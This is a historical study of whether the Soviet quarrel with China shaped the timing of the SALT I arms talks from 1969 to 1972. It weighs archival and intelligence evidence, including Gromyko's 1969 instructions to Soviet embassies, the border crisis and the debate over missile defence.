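# The Sino-Soviet Split and the Timing of SALT I

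## The talks, the three powers and what a claim about timing has to show

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union about the nuclear weapons each could use to strike the other's homeland. The first series, SALT I, began in November 1969 and ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited each side's systems for destroying incoming missile warheads and had no end date. The *Interim Agreement on Certain Measures with Respect to the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972) was a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles based on land (ICBMs) and on submarines (SLBMs). It covered neither bombers nor warhead numbers, a gap that the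 Arms Control Association, in *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022), called unfortunate.

During the same years, the Soviet Union was quarreling bitterly with China, its former ally. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969, eight months before SALT opened. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed in Moscow. A common explanation is that Soviet leaders came to terms with Washington because they feared that the United States and China would line up against them. This may explain why they wanted an agreement without explaining why it came when it did.

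### Why missiles and missile defences went together

Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to retaliate after a first strike. A good missile defence would weaken that threat, because interceptors might stop the victim's remaining missiles. The obvious response is to build more missiles or put more warheads on each one. A limit on interceptors therefore removes one reason to expand the offensive force. The two governments accepted this reasoning in the preamble to the ABM Treaty, where they called such limits "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". They again noted the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons in the preamble to the Interim Agreement.

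By 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union had switched positions on whether to limit missile defences and offensive weapons together. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, the United States proposed in 1966 and 1967 that both sides do without missile defences, and the Soviet government asked to include offensive weapons. In December 1970 Soviet negotiators formally proposed an agreement on defences first and offensive limits later. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, refused to separate the two, as the historians Garrity and Mahan recount in *Nixon and Arms Control*, using the secret White House recordings.

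According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Soviet ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks alone, by some 200 a year. The United States had kept 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs since 1967. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads apiece, each aimed at a separate target, and the freeze did not prevent this. A freeze on launchers would thus halt a Soviet programme while requiring the Americans to give up little. Their offer in return was restraint on Safeguard, their planned missile defence, which on paper was much more ambitious than the Soviet system around Moscow.

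Some American officials opposed linking limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles. They told the White House that strict limits on defences would by themselves ease the pressure to build missiles, so the Soviet plan to deal with defences first was acceptable. Nixon and Kissinger bypassed these officials and bargained through the Channel, a private line between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Neither the secretary of state nor the chief American negotiator knew about it. The main bargain of SALT I, a treaty on defences coupled with a freeze on offensive missiles, came out of the Channel.

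### The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China to 1968

The Soviet Union and China signed a thirty-year alliance in February 1950, and in October 1957 the Soviet government promised China a prototype atomic bomb. By the end of August 1960 every Soviet adviser had left China. Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) traces much of the break to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech against Stalin, which Mao Zedong took as a threat to his authority at home. In 1958 Khrushchev's government proposed a jointly owned submarine fleet, which Mao saw as an attempt to control China militarily. Siegelbaum's *Border Clashes with the Chinese* gives more weight to the dispute over nuclear aid. In both accounts, doctrine and national interest are hard to separate. Chinese leaders denounced "peaceful coexistence" with the West as kowtowing to imperialism, and Soviet leaders accused Mao of nationalism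 and sectarianism.

Arms control became part of this quarrel early. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet government told the Chinese that it was ending its nuclear assistance because the help would endanger test ban talks with the United States. Gerson reports that Chinese leaders concluded their ally was working with their enemies to hold them down. The 1963 test ban strengthened that belief. So if Soviet-American agreements and Sino-Soviet hostility occurred together, the agreements may have contributed to the hostility. Soviet leaders also had a reason to go slowly, because they had to expect that the Chinese would use any agreement with Washington as further evidence of collusion.

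The border and the Chinese bomb turned an argument among Communists into a military problem. Border incidents multiplied after 1960, and in 1963 Chinese claims to large parts of the Soviet Far East and Central Asia became a public issue. Border talks in 1964 failed. China tested its first nuclear device that October, the month Khrushchev fell from power. His successors tried to reconcile with China. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, went to Moscow in November, and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, saw Mao in Beijing in February 1965, but neither side would give way on the basic issues. The CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Relationship* (1973), an estimate agreed among the American intelligence agencies, placed the Soviet decision to reinforce the border some months after Kosygin's visit. In January 1966 the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Mongolia, and within the year it had a division there.

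The analysts could find no Chinese military move that had set this off. Chinese forces near the frontier were meagre and had not grown. They put the decision down to the political breakdown, uncertainty about where China was heading, and worry about what Chinese missiles would mean in later years. The scale was considerable:

- Before 1965 the Soviet air force kept fewer than 200 tactical aircraft in the border region. By the end of 1969 it had some 700.
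- Annual spending on the forces facing China rose from about 0.6 billion rubles in 1965 to some 1.5 billion in 1970, though the heads of three American military intelligence services had considerable reservations about the cost figures.
- At the end of 1969 CIA (1969) counted about 30 Soviet divisions in the border area and believed at least 13 of them ready for combat.

These are American estimates, and the agencies counted divisions differently, but they agree that the build-up came before the fighting. The CIA's *The Soviet Military Buildup Along the Chinese Border* (1968), written a year before the clashes on the Ussuri, described two and a half years of steady strengthening. The Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) summarises a review in which American commanders in the Pacific judged that Soviet conventional forces near the border had doubled in three years.

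Soviet planners also built up this force without reducing the one that faced NATO. The added expense of China gave the Soviet government good reason to want a quieter relationship with the United States. This is probably the best pre-1969 evidence that China drove Soviet policy on SALT. But the same reason existed in 1966 and 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson tried and failed to start talks. CIA analysts in 1973 thought that the build-up had followed a long-range plan, with little reaction to single incidents. Such steady pressure can explain a lasting Soviet interest in agreement, but not the timing of events in May 1971 or any other month.

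### What the standard claim says

The usual argument therefore adds a factor that did change, American dealings with China. Nixon and Kissinger tried to gain influence over the Soviet and Chinese governments by dealing with both while the two were hostile to each other, an approach that came to be called triangular diplomacy. According to this argument, Soviet leaders saw that the United States might side with China, and to prevent this they gave Nixon an arms agreement that they would otherwise have withheld or delayed.

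Kissinger certainly thought the United States could play China and the Soviet Union against each other. "We can whipsaw the two of them", he told Nixon in the spring of 1971, in a conversation that Garrity and Mahan transcribed. He believed the United States could move toward an outright alliance with China, and that threatening to do so would be enough to bring the Soviets back to serious bargaining. Nixon supposed that civilian Soviet leaders wanted détente, a relaxation of tension with the West, because of their weak economy and the trouble with China, but that their generals resisted it.

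The recordings are excellent evidence of what Nixon and Kissinger believed, but they cannot establish why the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, acted as it did. In them, the two men also discuss the danger that Soviet leaders, annoyed by the warming between Washington and Beijing, would let SALT fail. The same cause could therefore have hurried an agreement or delayed it. No date could contradict a theory that attributes every Soviet step forward and every Soviet delay to China.

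### Three dates, three questions

"The timing of SALT I" can mean at least three things, and a different Chinese event is the candidate cause for each.

The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union had announced on 1 July 1968 that they would hold them, before the Sino-Soviet fighting on the Ussuri River. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August and then Nixon's policy review in 1969 delayed the start. The Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 might also have affected the opening date, either by making Soviet leaders keener to begin or by distracting them.

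The United States and the Soviet Union announced their main bargain on 20 May 1971. They would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defences and, together with it, agree on certain limits on offensive weapons. American contacts with the Chinese leadership were under way by then but secret, so the argument about timing depends on what Soviet leaders knew or guessed about them.

The leaders met at a summit in May 1972. In January 1971, Kissinger had been hoping for one in autumn 1971. Two events that might explain the summit's timing are the July 1971 announcement that Nixon would visit China and the later visit itself.

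The State Department's collection of documents on the talks, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII, SALT I, 1969–1972*, divides the story at much the same points. One chapter ends with the announcement of 20 May 1971 and the next with the summit announcement of 12 October.

| Date | United States and Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| March 1969 | Nixon announces Safeguard (14 March) | Soviet and Chinese troops fight on Zhenbao, or Damansky, Island in the Ussuri (2 and 15 March) |
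| September–October 1969 | The two governments announce the start of SALT (October) | Kosygin and Zhou meet in Beijing (11 September); Sino-Soviet border talks open (20 October) |
| 17 November 1969 | SALT opens in Helsinki | |
| January 1970 | | American and Chinese diplomats resume formal talks in Warsaw |
| April 1970 | The main negotiations open in Vienna | |
| December 1970 | Soviet negotiators propose an agreement on missile defences alone | |
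| 9 January 1971 | Kissinger proposes the linked bargain to Dobrynin | |
| 20 May 1971 | Joint announcement of the linked bargain | |
| July 1971 | | Nixon announces that he will visit China |
| 12 October 1971 | Announcement of the Moscow summit | |
| February 1972 | | Nixon visits Beijing |
| April 1972 | Kissinger travels secretly to Moscow | |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the two agreements | |

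Four checks help guard against assuming that one event caused the next just because their dates are so close.

The supposed cause must have come before the Soviet concession it is meant to explain, and Soviet leaders must have known of it or suspected it. A secret American message to Beijing could put pressure on them only after the news, or the suspicion, reached Moscow. Soviet concessions made before then need another explanation.

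The best evidence of motive would be a record of Soviet leaders telling one another that China was the reason to settle now. Remarks by Soviet diplomats to Americans are weaker evidence, since a diplomat may be bargaining, and American guesses about Soviet motives are weaker still. Evidence of the best kind is scarce, and Gerson warned in 2010 that the central archives in Russia and China remained difficult to use. The lack of a Soviet document is therefore poor grounds for rejecting the claim, though it limits how confidently anyone can assert it.

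**Would another cause have led to the same date?** The United States proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964, and the Soviet government turned it down because, according to NTI, the Americans were so far ahead. As the Soviet Union caught up in missiles, it would have grown more willing to talk around the end of the decade with or without a quarrel with China. Smaller events can determine the exact month. In early 1971 Dobrynin attributed the slow progress in the Channel to the coming Soviet party congress, which met from 30 March to 9 April. Late in April Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviet side had accepted the outline of the bargain. The congress could account for that date even if China had no influence on it.

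If fear of China made Soviet leaders more willing to make concessions to reach an agreement, they should have given up something they had been holding out for. In December 1970 they proposed limits on defences alone. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed to Dobrynin an agreement on defences, together with a halt to new ICBM construction while the two sides negotiated offensive limits. A proposal on submarine missiles was to follow. Soviet movement from the first proposal toward the second would be a concession, whatever caused it. If only the summit date moved, by some months, and the terms stayed the same, the effect would be much smaller and would support a smaller claim about China.

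## The 1969 border fighting and the Soviet delay in opening the talks

By June 1969 the United States had offered to begin SALT, but the Soviet government did not name a date until 25 October. During those months Soviet leaders were threatening China and trying to make it negotiate over the border. The conflict with China made them more careful not to offend the Americans, but it probably also delayed the talks.

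### The ambush on the Ussuri

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops opened fire on Soviet border troops patrolling Zhenbao, a disputed island in the frozen Ussuri River. The Soviet government reported that 31 of its troops were killed. Border incidents had been growing more frequent for years, but Soviet guards had commonly answered Chinese challenges with water hoses and sticks. Deaths had been rare, and none had come from gunfire.

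Each government blamed the other for the fighting. Goldstein's *Return to Zhenbao Island* reports on interviews with eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists in 2000. All the Russians said the fighting began with a Chinese ambush, and the Chinese specialists broadly agreed. The Chinese testimony carries more weight because it contradicts their own government's account. One of the Chinese specialists, the historian Li Danhui, said Chinese troops had tried at least twice before to provoke such a fight, but the Soviet guards had retreated.

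China's motive is still uncertain. Many writers have seen the ambush as a show of resolve after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Goldstein doubted this, since the Soviet Union had intervened in Eastern Europe before and the invasion revealed little new. Li thought that Mao wanted to open the way to relations with the United States. Yang Kuisong, another Chinese historian, thought that Mao seriously considered such relations only after American approaches and a war scare that autumn.

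The attack surprised Soviet leaders, who had not chosen its timing with SALT in mind. Changes in their policy over the next months could therefore be effects of the crisis.

Soviet troops counterattacked on 15 March but failed to drive the Chinese off the island. That afternoon Soviet radio stations hinted at nuclear war in Chinese-language broadcasts. Six days later Radio Moscow denied that there had been any nuclear threat, and Kosygin tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator refused to connect him, cursed him as a revisionist and hung up. On 29 March the Soviet government proposed to resume the border negotiations that had broken down in 1964. The Chinese agreed to discuss only navigation on the border rivers.

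Soviet diplomats also took their government's account of the fighting to Western capitals. According to Cohen's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement*, a classified CIA study finished after May 1970, they had never before asked NATO governments for understanding against the Chinese.

### Who was waiting for whom

In the spring of 1969 the Soviets were waiting for the Americans to finish Nixon's policy review. *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*, the State Department's collection of documents for these months, includes a record of a dinner on 5 May between Dobrynin and Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador in Moscow. Dobrynin said that his government had told him more than a month earlier not to raise SALT on his own initiative. He said Soviet leaders were annoyed by American newspaper reports that economic pressure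 made them eager for talks. They were also very suspicious, he said, because the Americans kept delaying and were accusing the Soviet Union of building forces for a first strike. Three days later he told William Rogers, the secretary of state, that the important thing was to fix an opening date.

On 27 May, ten weeks after the second battle on the Ussuri, Kosygin wrote to Nixon that the Soviet government was awaiting his views on when to begin the talks. The March fighting had evidently neither persuaded Soviet leaders to withdraw nor made them press harder. Kissinger noticed how relaxed the letter was about SALT and suggested to Nixon that Soviet leaders did not want to seem too eager and wanted to see whether political debate in the United States would force him into restraint without any Soviet concession.

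Another American assessment that May gave reasons for Soviet caution that had nothing to do with China. Soviet officers disagreed among themselves about weapons programmes and with civilian leaders about who should have the last word on military matters. Preparations for the next five-year economic plan sharpened these disputes. Giving the military some of the weapons it wanted might, according to the assessment, affect the civilian leaders' attitude to SALT.

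On 11 June Dobrynin called on Kissinger before returning to Moscow for consultations. By Kissinger's account in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*, Dobrynin praised the administration for moving one step at a time and offering SALT only after it had set the main outlines of its policy. The Soviets therefore had the American offer by then. When Kissinger remarked that China was still a Soviet ally, Dobrynin answered emphatically that China was "our chief security problem".

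Soviet trouble with China could explain all or part of the 136-day delay from 11 June to 25 October 1969, but not the months before June, when the United States was not ready for talks.

### Gromyko's instructions to his embassies

On 15 June, four days after Dobrynin's conversation with Kissinger, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent all Soviet embassies a circular telegram, which Cohen quotes at length. Gromyko warned that China had become a definite danger and told his diplomats to help contain it politically. Their new tasks included preventing an agreement between China and the major Western powers. He wrote that the Americans appeared neutral in public but, since the fighting on the Ussuri, had increasingly seen the usefulness of pressing the Soviet Union "from two flanks -- NATO and China".

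Gromyko then said that Soviet diplomats should show "restraint, moderation and flexibility" toward the United States and avoid complications with it. The purpose was to strengthen those in Washington whose views on China suited the Soviet government.

Gromyko's instructions to his embassies are the best evidence in the study that China softened Soviet policy toward the United States. He was writing to his own diplomats, so he had no need to impress an American listener, and he himself gave China as the reason. He also described the fear behind triangular diplomacy two years before Nixon announced his trip to Beijing. But Gromyko asked only for good behaviour. The passages that Cohen quotes contain no concession on weapons and do not mention SALT.

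Soviet diplomats soon began urging Western governments not to move closer to China. On 16 June the first secretary of the embassy in Rome asked Italy to reconsider its policy on recognising the Chinese government, suggesting that complete isolation might induce the Chinese leaders to change course. Two days later another Soviet official warned that recognition would be only the start of Canada's troubles. A Soviet diplomat in Ottawa claimed that the Americans had prompted Canada's move towards recognition to see how it would be received. On 18 July a deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, complained to Arthur Goldberg, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States was inclined to deal with the Chinese against Soviet interests and was thereby encouraging Chinese belligerence.

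Brezhnev proposed a collective security system for Asia on 7 June, but he did not say clearly what it would involve, and Asian governments did not support it. Cohen judged that the campaign to isolate China had failed by early September.

Promptly agreeing to the SALT talks would have been an obvious way to follow Gromyko's instruction about the United States, but Soviet leaders did not do so that summer.

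### The threat to China's nuclear sites

In mid-July Nixon eased American restrictions on travel to China and on buying Chinese goods. Cohen thought that Soviet officials saw this as encouraging the Chinese to step up their probing of the border. The next serious clash, which Soviet troops probably started, came on 13 August in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, where Soviet forces badly beat a Chinese unit. Kissinger at first assumed that the Chinese were the more aggressive side. Goldstein, drawing on Kissinger's memoirs, recounts that he changed his mind after seeing on a map that the Xinjiang incidents happened a few miles from a Soviet railhead and several hundred miles from any Chinese one.

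Five days after the clash, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer serving as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Burr (2001) published Stearman's record and the American reactions to it in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*. The State Department considered the question a curiosity and a Soviet attack less likely than not. Kissinger disagreed, writing in the margin of another paper that "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly".

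Other Soviet officials made similar remarks. A Soviet general in Tehran said his government would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if the Chinese attacked with major forces. At the United Nations, the diplomat Arkady Shevchenko said the Chinese were wrong to rule out the Soviet use of anything larger than tactical nuclear weapons.

Whether Soviet leaders were seriously planning a strike remains unknown. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon in September that the Soviets meant to frighten the Chinese into negotiating. Cohen wrote that the Soviets "threatened -- but only threatened" an attack. Burr left open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate the Chinese, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. The answer matters for SALT because leaders who expected to bomb China within weeks would have had a different reason to delay the talks than leaders who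 were bluffing.

Soviet threats frightened the Chinese leadership. On 27 August American officials revealed that the Soviet government had reportedly asked its Warsaw Pact allies about a strike on the Chinese test site at Lop Nor. Mao and Zhou heard of this within a day and ordered a general mobilisation.

Kosygin sought a meeting in September, when he and Zhou travelled to Hanoi after the death of the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. The Chinese answered so late that Kosygin was already in Soviet Central Asia on his way home. He turned back and met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. They discussed the border, trade and the return of ambassadors, and Zhou afterwards advised Mao to accept negotiations.

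A new threat against the Chinese nuclear programme appeared in a London newspaper on 16 September, and Zhou wrote to Kosygin two days later demanding an end to such threats. The Soviet reply did not mention them. Mao and Zhou decided that war was imminent, and most senior Chinese leaders left Beijing before the border talks began there on 20 October. The Chinese government had nevertheless announced on 7 October that it would negotiate, and had dropped its demand that the Soviet side first admit that the nineteenth-century border treaties were unequal. In a report that Burr summarises, CIA analysts thought that the Chinese had "flinched" under Soviet military pressure.

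### Why the Soviet reply came in October

Cohen argued that the Soviet leaders put China first among their problems. Until they could draw the Chinese into negotiations, they set aside SALT, talks about Berlin and an agreement with West Germany to renounce the use of force. They thought the Americans would expect a government facing a border war to bargain from weakness, so they preferred not to begin SALT while more clashes were likely. They also feared that larger battles would lead the United States to go beyond its small gestures toward China. Once border talks opened, they no longer had to worry about appearing weak and had less reason to fear an American move toward China. On 25 October, five days after the border talks began, the Soviet government announced that SALT would start on 17 November.

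Cohen drew part of his evidence from speeches at the United Nations. In 1968 Gromyko had devoted half of his speech there to disarmament. On 18 September 1969 Nixon referred in his own UN speech to the Soviet failure to reply on SALT. Gromyko spoke the next day, did not mention the talks and left disarmament to the end. He dwelt on Soviet strength and the destructive power of Soviet nuclear weapons. Cohen read this as sensitivity to any suggestion that the quarrel with China had made the Soviet Union vulnerable, but he allowed that indecision in Moscow over disarmament might also explain it.

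He had several remarks by Soviet citizens too:

| Date (1969) | Speaker | Explanation of the delay, or comment on it |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | A Soviet journalist in Washington | The reply would wait until the Soviet side had clarified the American attitude to China |
| 8 September | A Soviet representative at the United Nations | The Soviet government would face a political constraint if it had to punish China militarily |
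| Early October | A source whose name censors removed from the study | After the meeting between Kosygin and Zhou, "we may now have greater freedom" |
| 13 October | A KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in London | "China" |
| 3 November | The acting editor of the Soviet weekly *New Times* | Preoccupation with China was part of the reason |

A KGB officer serving as second secretary said that China was the whole reason for the Soviet delay in opening SALT. He implied that an answer would come when Soviet leaders had sorted out their thinking about the Chinese. China had not yet told the Soviet government when the border talks would start.

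All five speakers linked the delay to China, but their explanations differed. The representative at the United Nations described a government that might use force and did not want SALT to get in the way. That would have been a serious consideration if Soviet leaders were planning a strike, but if they were bluffing, the remark may have been part of the bluff. The journalist said Soviet leaders needed more information about American intentions, and the editor may have meant only that they were busy.

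None of the five said that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid looking weak. Cohen inferred this from Soviet conduct, writing that Soviet leaders "were acting as though they believed" that the Americans would see them as weak. His most direct evidence is a later report that Soviet officials thought a breakdown of the border talks would damage their position in SALT. His explanation is plausible, but the documents give much stronger support to the broader claim that China contributed to the delay.

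The speakers also had reasons to mention China to Americans. Gromyko had told his embassies to persuade Western governments that China was dangerous. Blaming the Chinese was also a convenient excuse, since it implied that Soviet leaders still wanted the talks and it hid any quarrel among them. But a government afraid of looking weak would hardly want its officials to say that a border dispute had stopped it from dealing with the United States. This is evidence that the remarks were sincere, and also some evidence against Cohen's account of why the dispute mattered.

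The reasons American officials had given in May could still have applied that summer. Soviet leaders may still have resented the American delay or wanted not to appear eager, and the generals may still have been resisting. Kissinger had also told Dobrynin on 11 June that any really large improvement in relations depended on ending the war in Vietnam, so Soviet leaders had little reason to expect much from a quick reply. Decisions in Moscow could be slow in any case. Dobrynin had told Thompson that Brezhnev and Kosygin's agreement was not enough if the rest of the Politburo objected, and that he himself had to win over a majority of its members. Cohen accepted that the delay undoubtedly had other reasons.

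His explanation has the advantage of accounting for the end of the delay as well as the delay itself. The danger of a border war receded in the last week of October, and the Soviet reply followed within days. There is no obvious reason why resentment, pride or military opposition would have ended that week. But this is a single coincidence of dates, and a decision that was slow for other reasons could have come at the same time. The conflict with China probably caused some of the nineteen-week delay, but the evidence does not show how much.

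### Three governments without a settled strategy

Cohen's ranking of Soviet priorities suggests a more orderly policy than Soviet leaders seem to have had. Within six months they threatened China with nuclear war, tried to telephone Mao, proposed negotiations, promoted an Asian security system that they could not describe, hinted at an attack on Lop Nor and sent Kosygin to Beijing. Brezhnev generally took the harder line and Kosygin the more conciliatory one. Historians still lack the Soviet records that would show whether and how the two men settled their differences.

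American policy was also unsettled. Nixon ordered a review of policy toward China on 5 February but did not have the final version until 8 August. In early August he asked the president of Pakistan to tell Zhou that the United States would welcome better relations, but he was so vague that Kissinger had his staff clarify the message to the Pakistani ambassador four weeks later. A similar message through Romania did not reach Zhou until 7 September. Meanwhile, William Hyland of Kissinger's staff wrote in a memorandum that Burr describes that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States.

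The Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies in the party and state, had left China with few working embassies and a divided leadership. Four marshals whom Mao had asked to study foreign policy advised in July that China should keep opposing both superpowers, but by 17 September they favoured resuming talks with the Americans. That month, however, Mao and Zhou wrongly concluded that the United States was supporting the Soviet Union and waiting to join a war late on the winning side.

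Soviet leaders were making a similar mistake about American plans. When Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator, called for better relations with China on 21 March, Soviet officials suspected that the Nixon administration was behind him. They reacted the same way on 5 September, when Elliot Richardson, an under secretary of state, said that Soviet fears would not stop the United States from trying to improve relations with China. It seemed to Soviet officials that the Americans had twice timed an approach to China to coincide with bloodshed on the border.

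Soviet leaders already strongly feared an understanding between the United States and China when little of one existed. This partly supports the standard argument about triangular diplomacy, because they did not need proof of secret contacts before they reacted. But the timing weakens the argument. Nixon and Kissinger were not yet skilfully using China to get an early start to SALT, and if the Soviet journalist in Washington was right, American gestures toward China made the Soviet government wait longer.

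Because Soviet leaders had no settled strategy, preoccupation is also a more likely cause of the delay. They were improvising from week to week and disagreed about China, so they may have put off their answer on SALT without calculating how strong or weak they would look in the negotiations. The border conflict would still have delayed the talks, by distracting them.

### The border talks and the opening in Helsinki

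The border talks deadlocked almost at once. The Chinese demanded that Soviet troops leave Mongolia and all the areas that China called disputed. They also wanted a written promise that the Soviet Union would not attack, with or without nuclear weapons. Soviet negotiators refused and offered a non-aggression pact only as part of a final border settlement. In Cohen's account, Brezhnev already knew by 27 October that the Chinese did not intend to negotiate seriously, but he spoke hopefully in public and called Zhou "comrade". Although they had no settlement, Soviet leaders had gone ahead with SALT because the shooting had stopped and the Chinese had joined the talks.

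Soviet diplomats told foreigners that the border talks would remove their main problem with China, which Cohen saw as an attempt to strengthen the Soviet position with the Americans. The Chinese set out to undermine this effort. On 6 November a Communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported that the border talks were not going smoothly, and Chinese officials confirmed the report to foreign diplomats. SALT opened in Helsinki eleven days later.

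Cohen also concluded that Soviet leaders had taken care not to provoke the United States while the border was dangerous, but felt freer to press their interests against the West once it was quieter, even if that worsened relations with Washington. If he was right, the threat from China moderated Soviet policy most in the summer, before the talks began, and the Soviet delegation may have been less willing to make concessions by the time the negotiators met.

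The opening of SALT affected Chinese policy in turn. In early December a Chinese foreign ministry official said that his government took Soviet participation as a message to Beijing that the Soviet Union had no worries in the west and could turn its full military attention to China. Chinese leaders wanted Moscow to believe that they too could ease tensions on one of their fronts. That month they responded to an American approach in Warsaw, and on 20 January 1970, two months after SALT began, American and Chinese diplomats resumed their formal talks there.

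## China as a subject of the talks: missile defence and the Soviet offer of joint action

China also came up in the negotiations. A country with a few nuclear missiles could hit either superpower, and a nuclear explosion of uncertain origin could bring the two into conflict. American planners first proposed missile defences against this danger, while Soviet negotiators offered joint action with the United States. If fear of China drove the bargaining, at least one of the two governments should have insisted on its own solution.

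### The case for a thin defence

The argument for defending the United States against China predated Nixon's presidency. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara, Johnson's secretary of defence, said that a defence against a full Soviet attack would be futile because the Soviets could overcome it by building more missiles. He then announced a light defence against China, soon named Sentinel. China had no missile that could reach the United States, but McNamara expected it to have some in the 1970s. He thought a Chinese attack would be suicidal, but that Chinese leaders might miscalculate. He also argued that a light defence would show Asian countries that the United States meant to resist Chinese nuclear blackmail, giving them less reason to build their own bombs.

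Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department on the SALT delegation, describes a programme in two phases. The first would protect two American missile sites, and the second would defend cities across the country against a Chinese attack, an accidental launch or land-based Soviet missiles. The biography treats these as the ostensible aims and says the main one was to give American negotiators something to trade. Nitze approved of both the defensive and the bargaining aims and lobbied for the programme, which passed the Senate by one vote in August 1969.

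A system of this kind might have coped with a Chinese attack, but not with a Soviet one. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, the chance that both fail and the missile gets through is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In an attack of 20 missiles, an average of 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 would get through, and the chance that none would is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. The figures below extend the example to larger attacks and are illustrations, not estimates of how well Safeguard would have worked.

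| Incoming warheads | Interceptors fired at each | Interceptors needed | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 40 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 73% |

A defender who had bought only the 40 interceptors needed against China would do far worse than the third row suggests. Those interceptors could engage 20 of the 1,000 warheads, leaving the other 980 unopposed. The attacker could also keep ahead cheaply, because the defender would need two to five more interceptors for each extra warhead.

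The example overstates how well the defence would work, because it assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. In practice they would all have depended on the same radars. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the radars fail and every interceptor misses, the average number of missiles getting through in an attack by 20 rises from 0.8 to 2.7. The interceptors of the time also carried nuclear warheads, and Nitze opposed a moratorium on testing partly because nobody knew how several nuclear explosions close together would affect the rest of the system.

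### Why a defence against China worried the Soviet Union

Even if Phase Two could not have stopped a Soviet attack, the Soviet government may have had reason to object to it. The few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike would look much like a Chinese attack, and a thin defence might stop most of them.

Radars were the other difficulty, because defending a whole country requires radars that cover all of it, even if the expected attack is small. Radars take longer to build than interceptors, as Kissinger explained to Dobrynin in June 1970. A government that had finished a nationwide radar network for use against China could therefore add interceptors quickly, leaving its rival little time to respond. American officials had this worry about the Soviet Union. At a National Security Council meeting on 10 November 1969, Nitze described the Soviet system around Moscow as rudimentary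 but said that expanding it, or its radars, would pose a major threat.

By June 1970 the United States was proposing that each side limit its missile defences to "national command authority levels", meaning a defence of the capital. This would have left every other American city open to Chinese missiles. The administration had offered to give up nationwide defence against China two years before the ABM Treaty prohibited it, and without waiting for the Chinese threat to recede. Domestic opposition to missile defence made the offer easier. *America's Cold Warrior* judges it implausible that the United States would ever have built a missile defence system even around Washington or New York.

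The Soviet side gave up less because its existing system protected only Moscow. Some of the old purpose survived in the final terms. American briefing notes on the agreements, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), still listed protection against "small and accidental attacks" among the advantages of defending Washington. But a Chinese leader could have attacked another American city instead.

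China's main influence through missile defence was probably indirect. A future Chinese threat helped the administration justify Safeguard to Congress, and Safeguard gave the Soviets something to negotiate about. In December 1969 Kissinger sent Nixon a paper on Soviet policy that he called speculative. It listed Soviet concern over Safeguard as one of the main incentives behind the Soviet position at Helsinki. The paper appears in *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*, a chapter of the *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume on the Soviet Union from January 1969 to October 1970. China's influence here came from the Chinese bomb and did not depend on the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing or on Nixon's approaches to Mao.

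### Dobrynin's definition and Nixon's note

On the evening of 10 June 1970, Kissinger and Dobrynin met aboard the presidential yacht, the *Sequoia*, and talked until one in the morning. Dobrynin asked what the Americans meant by a limited agreement on SALT. Kissinger said they meant a ceiling on offensive weapons and a limit on missile defences to the capitals. Dobrynin objected that this was hardly limited, since it covered the whole range of strategic forces.

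According to Kissinger's record in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Dobrynin then said that the Soviet Union would probably prefer a limit on missile defences "with some general agreement about protection against provocative attacks". He explained that he meant attacks by third countries. Kissinger replied that this was almost certainly unacceptable and that a package covering all strategic forces would be more useful.

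Five days later Kissinger sent Nixon a summary that his aide Winston Lord had drafted. According to the summary, the Soviet definition "consists of limiting ABMs to defense against third country attacks". Nixon wrote "very significant!", "China" and "phase II" beside this sentence.

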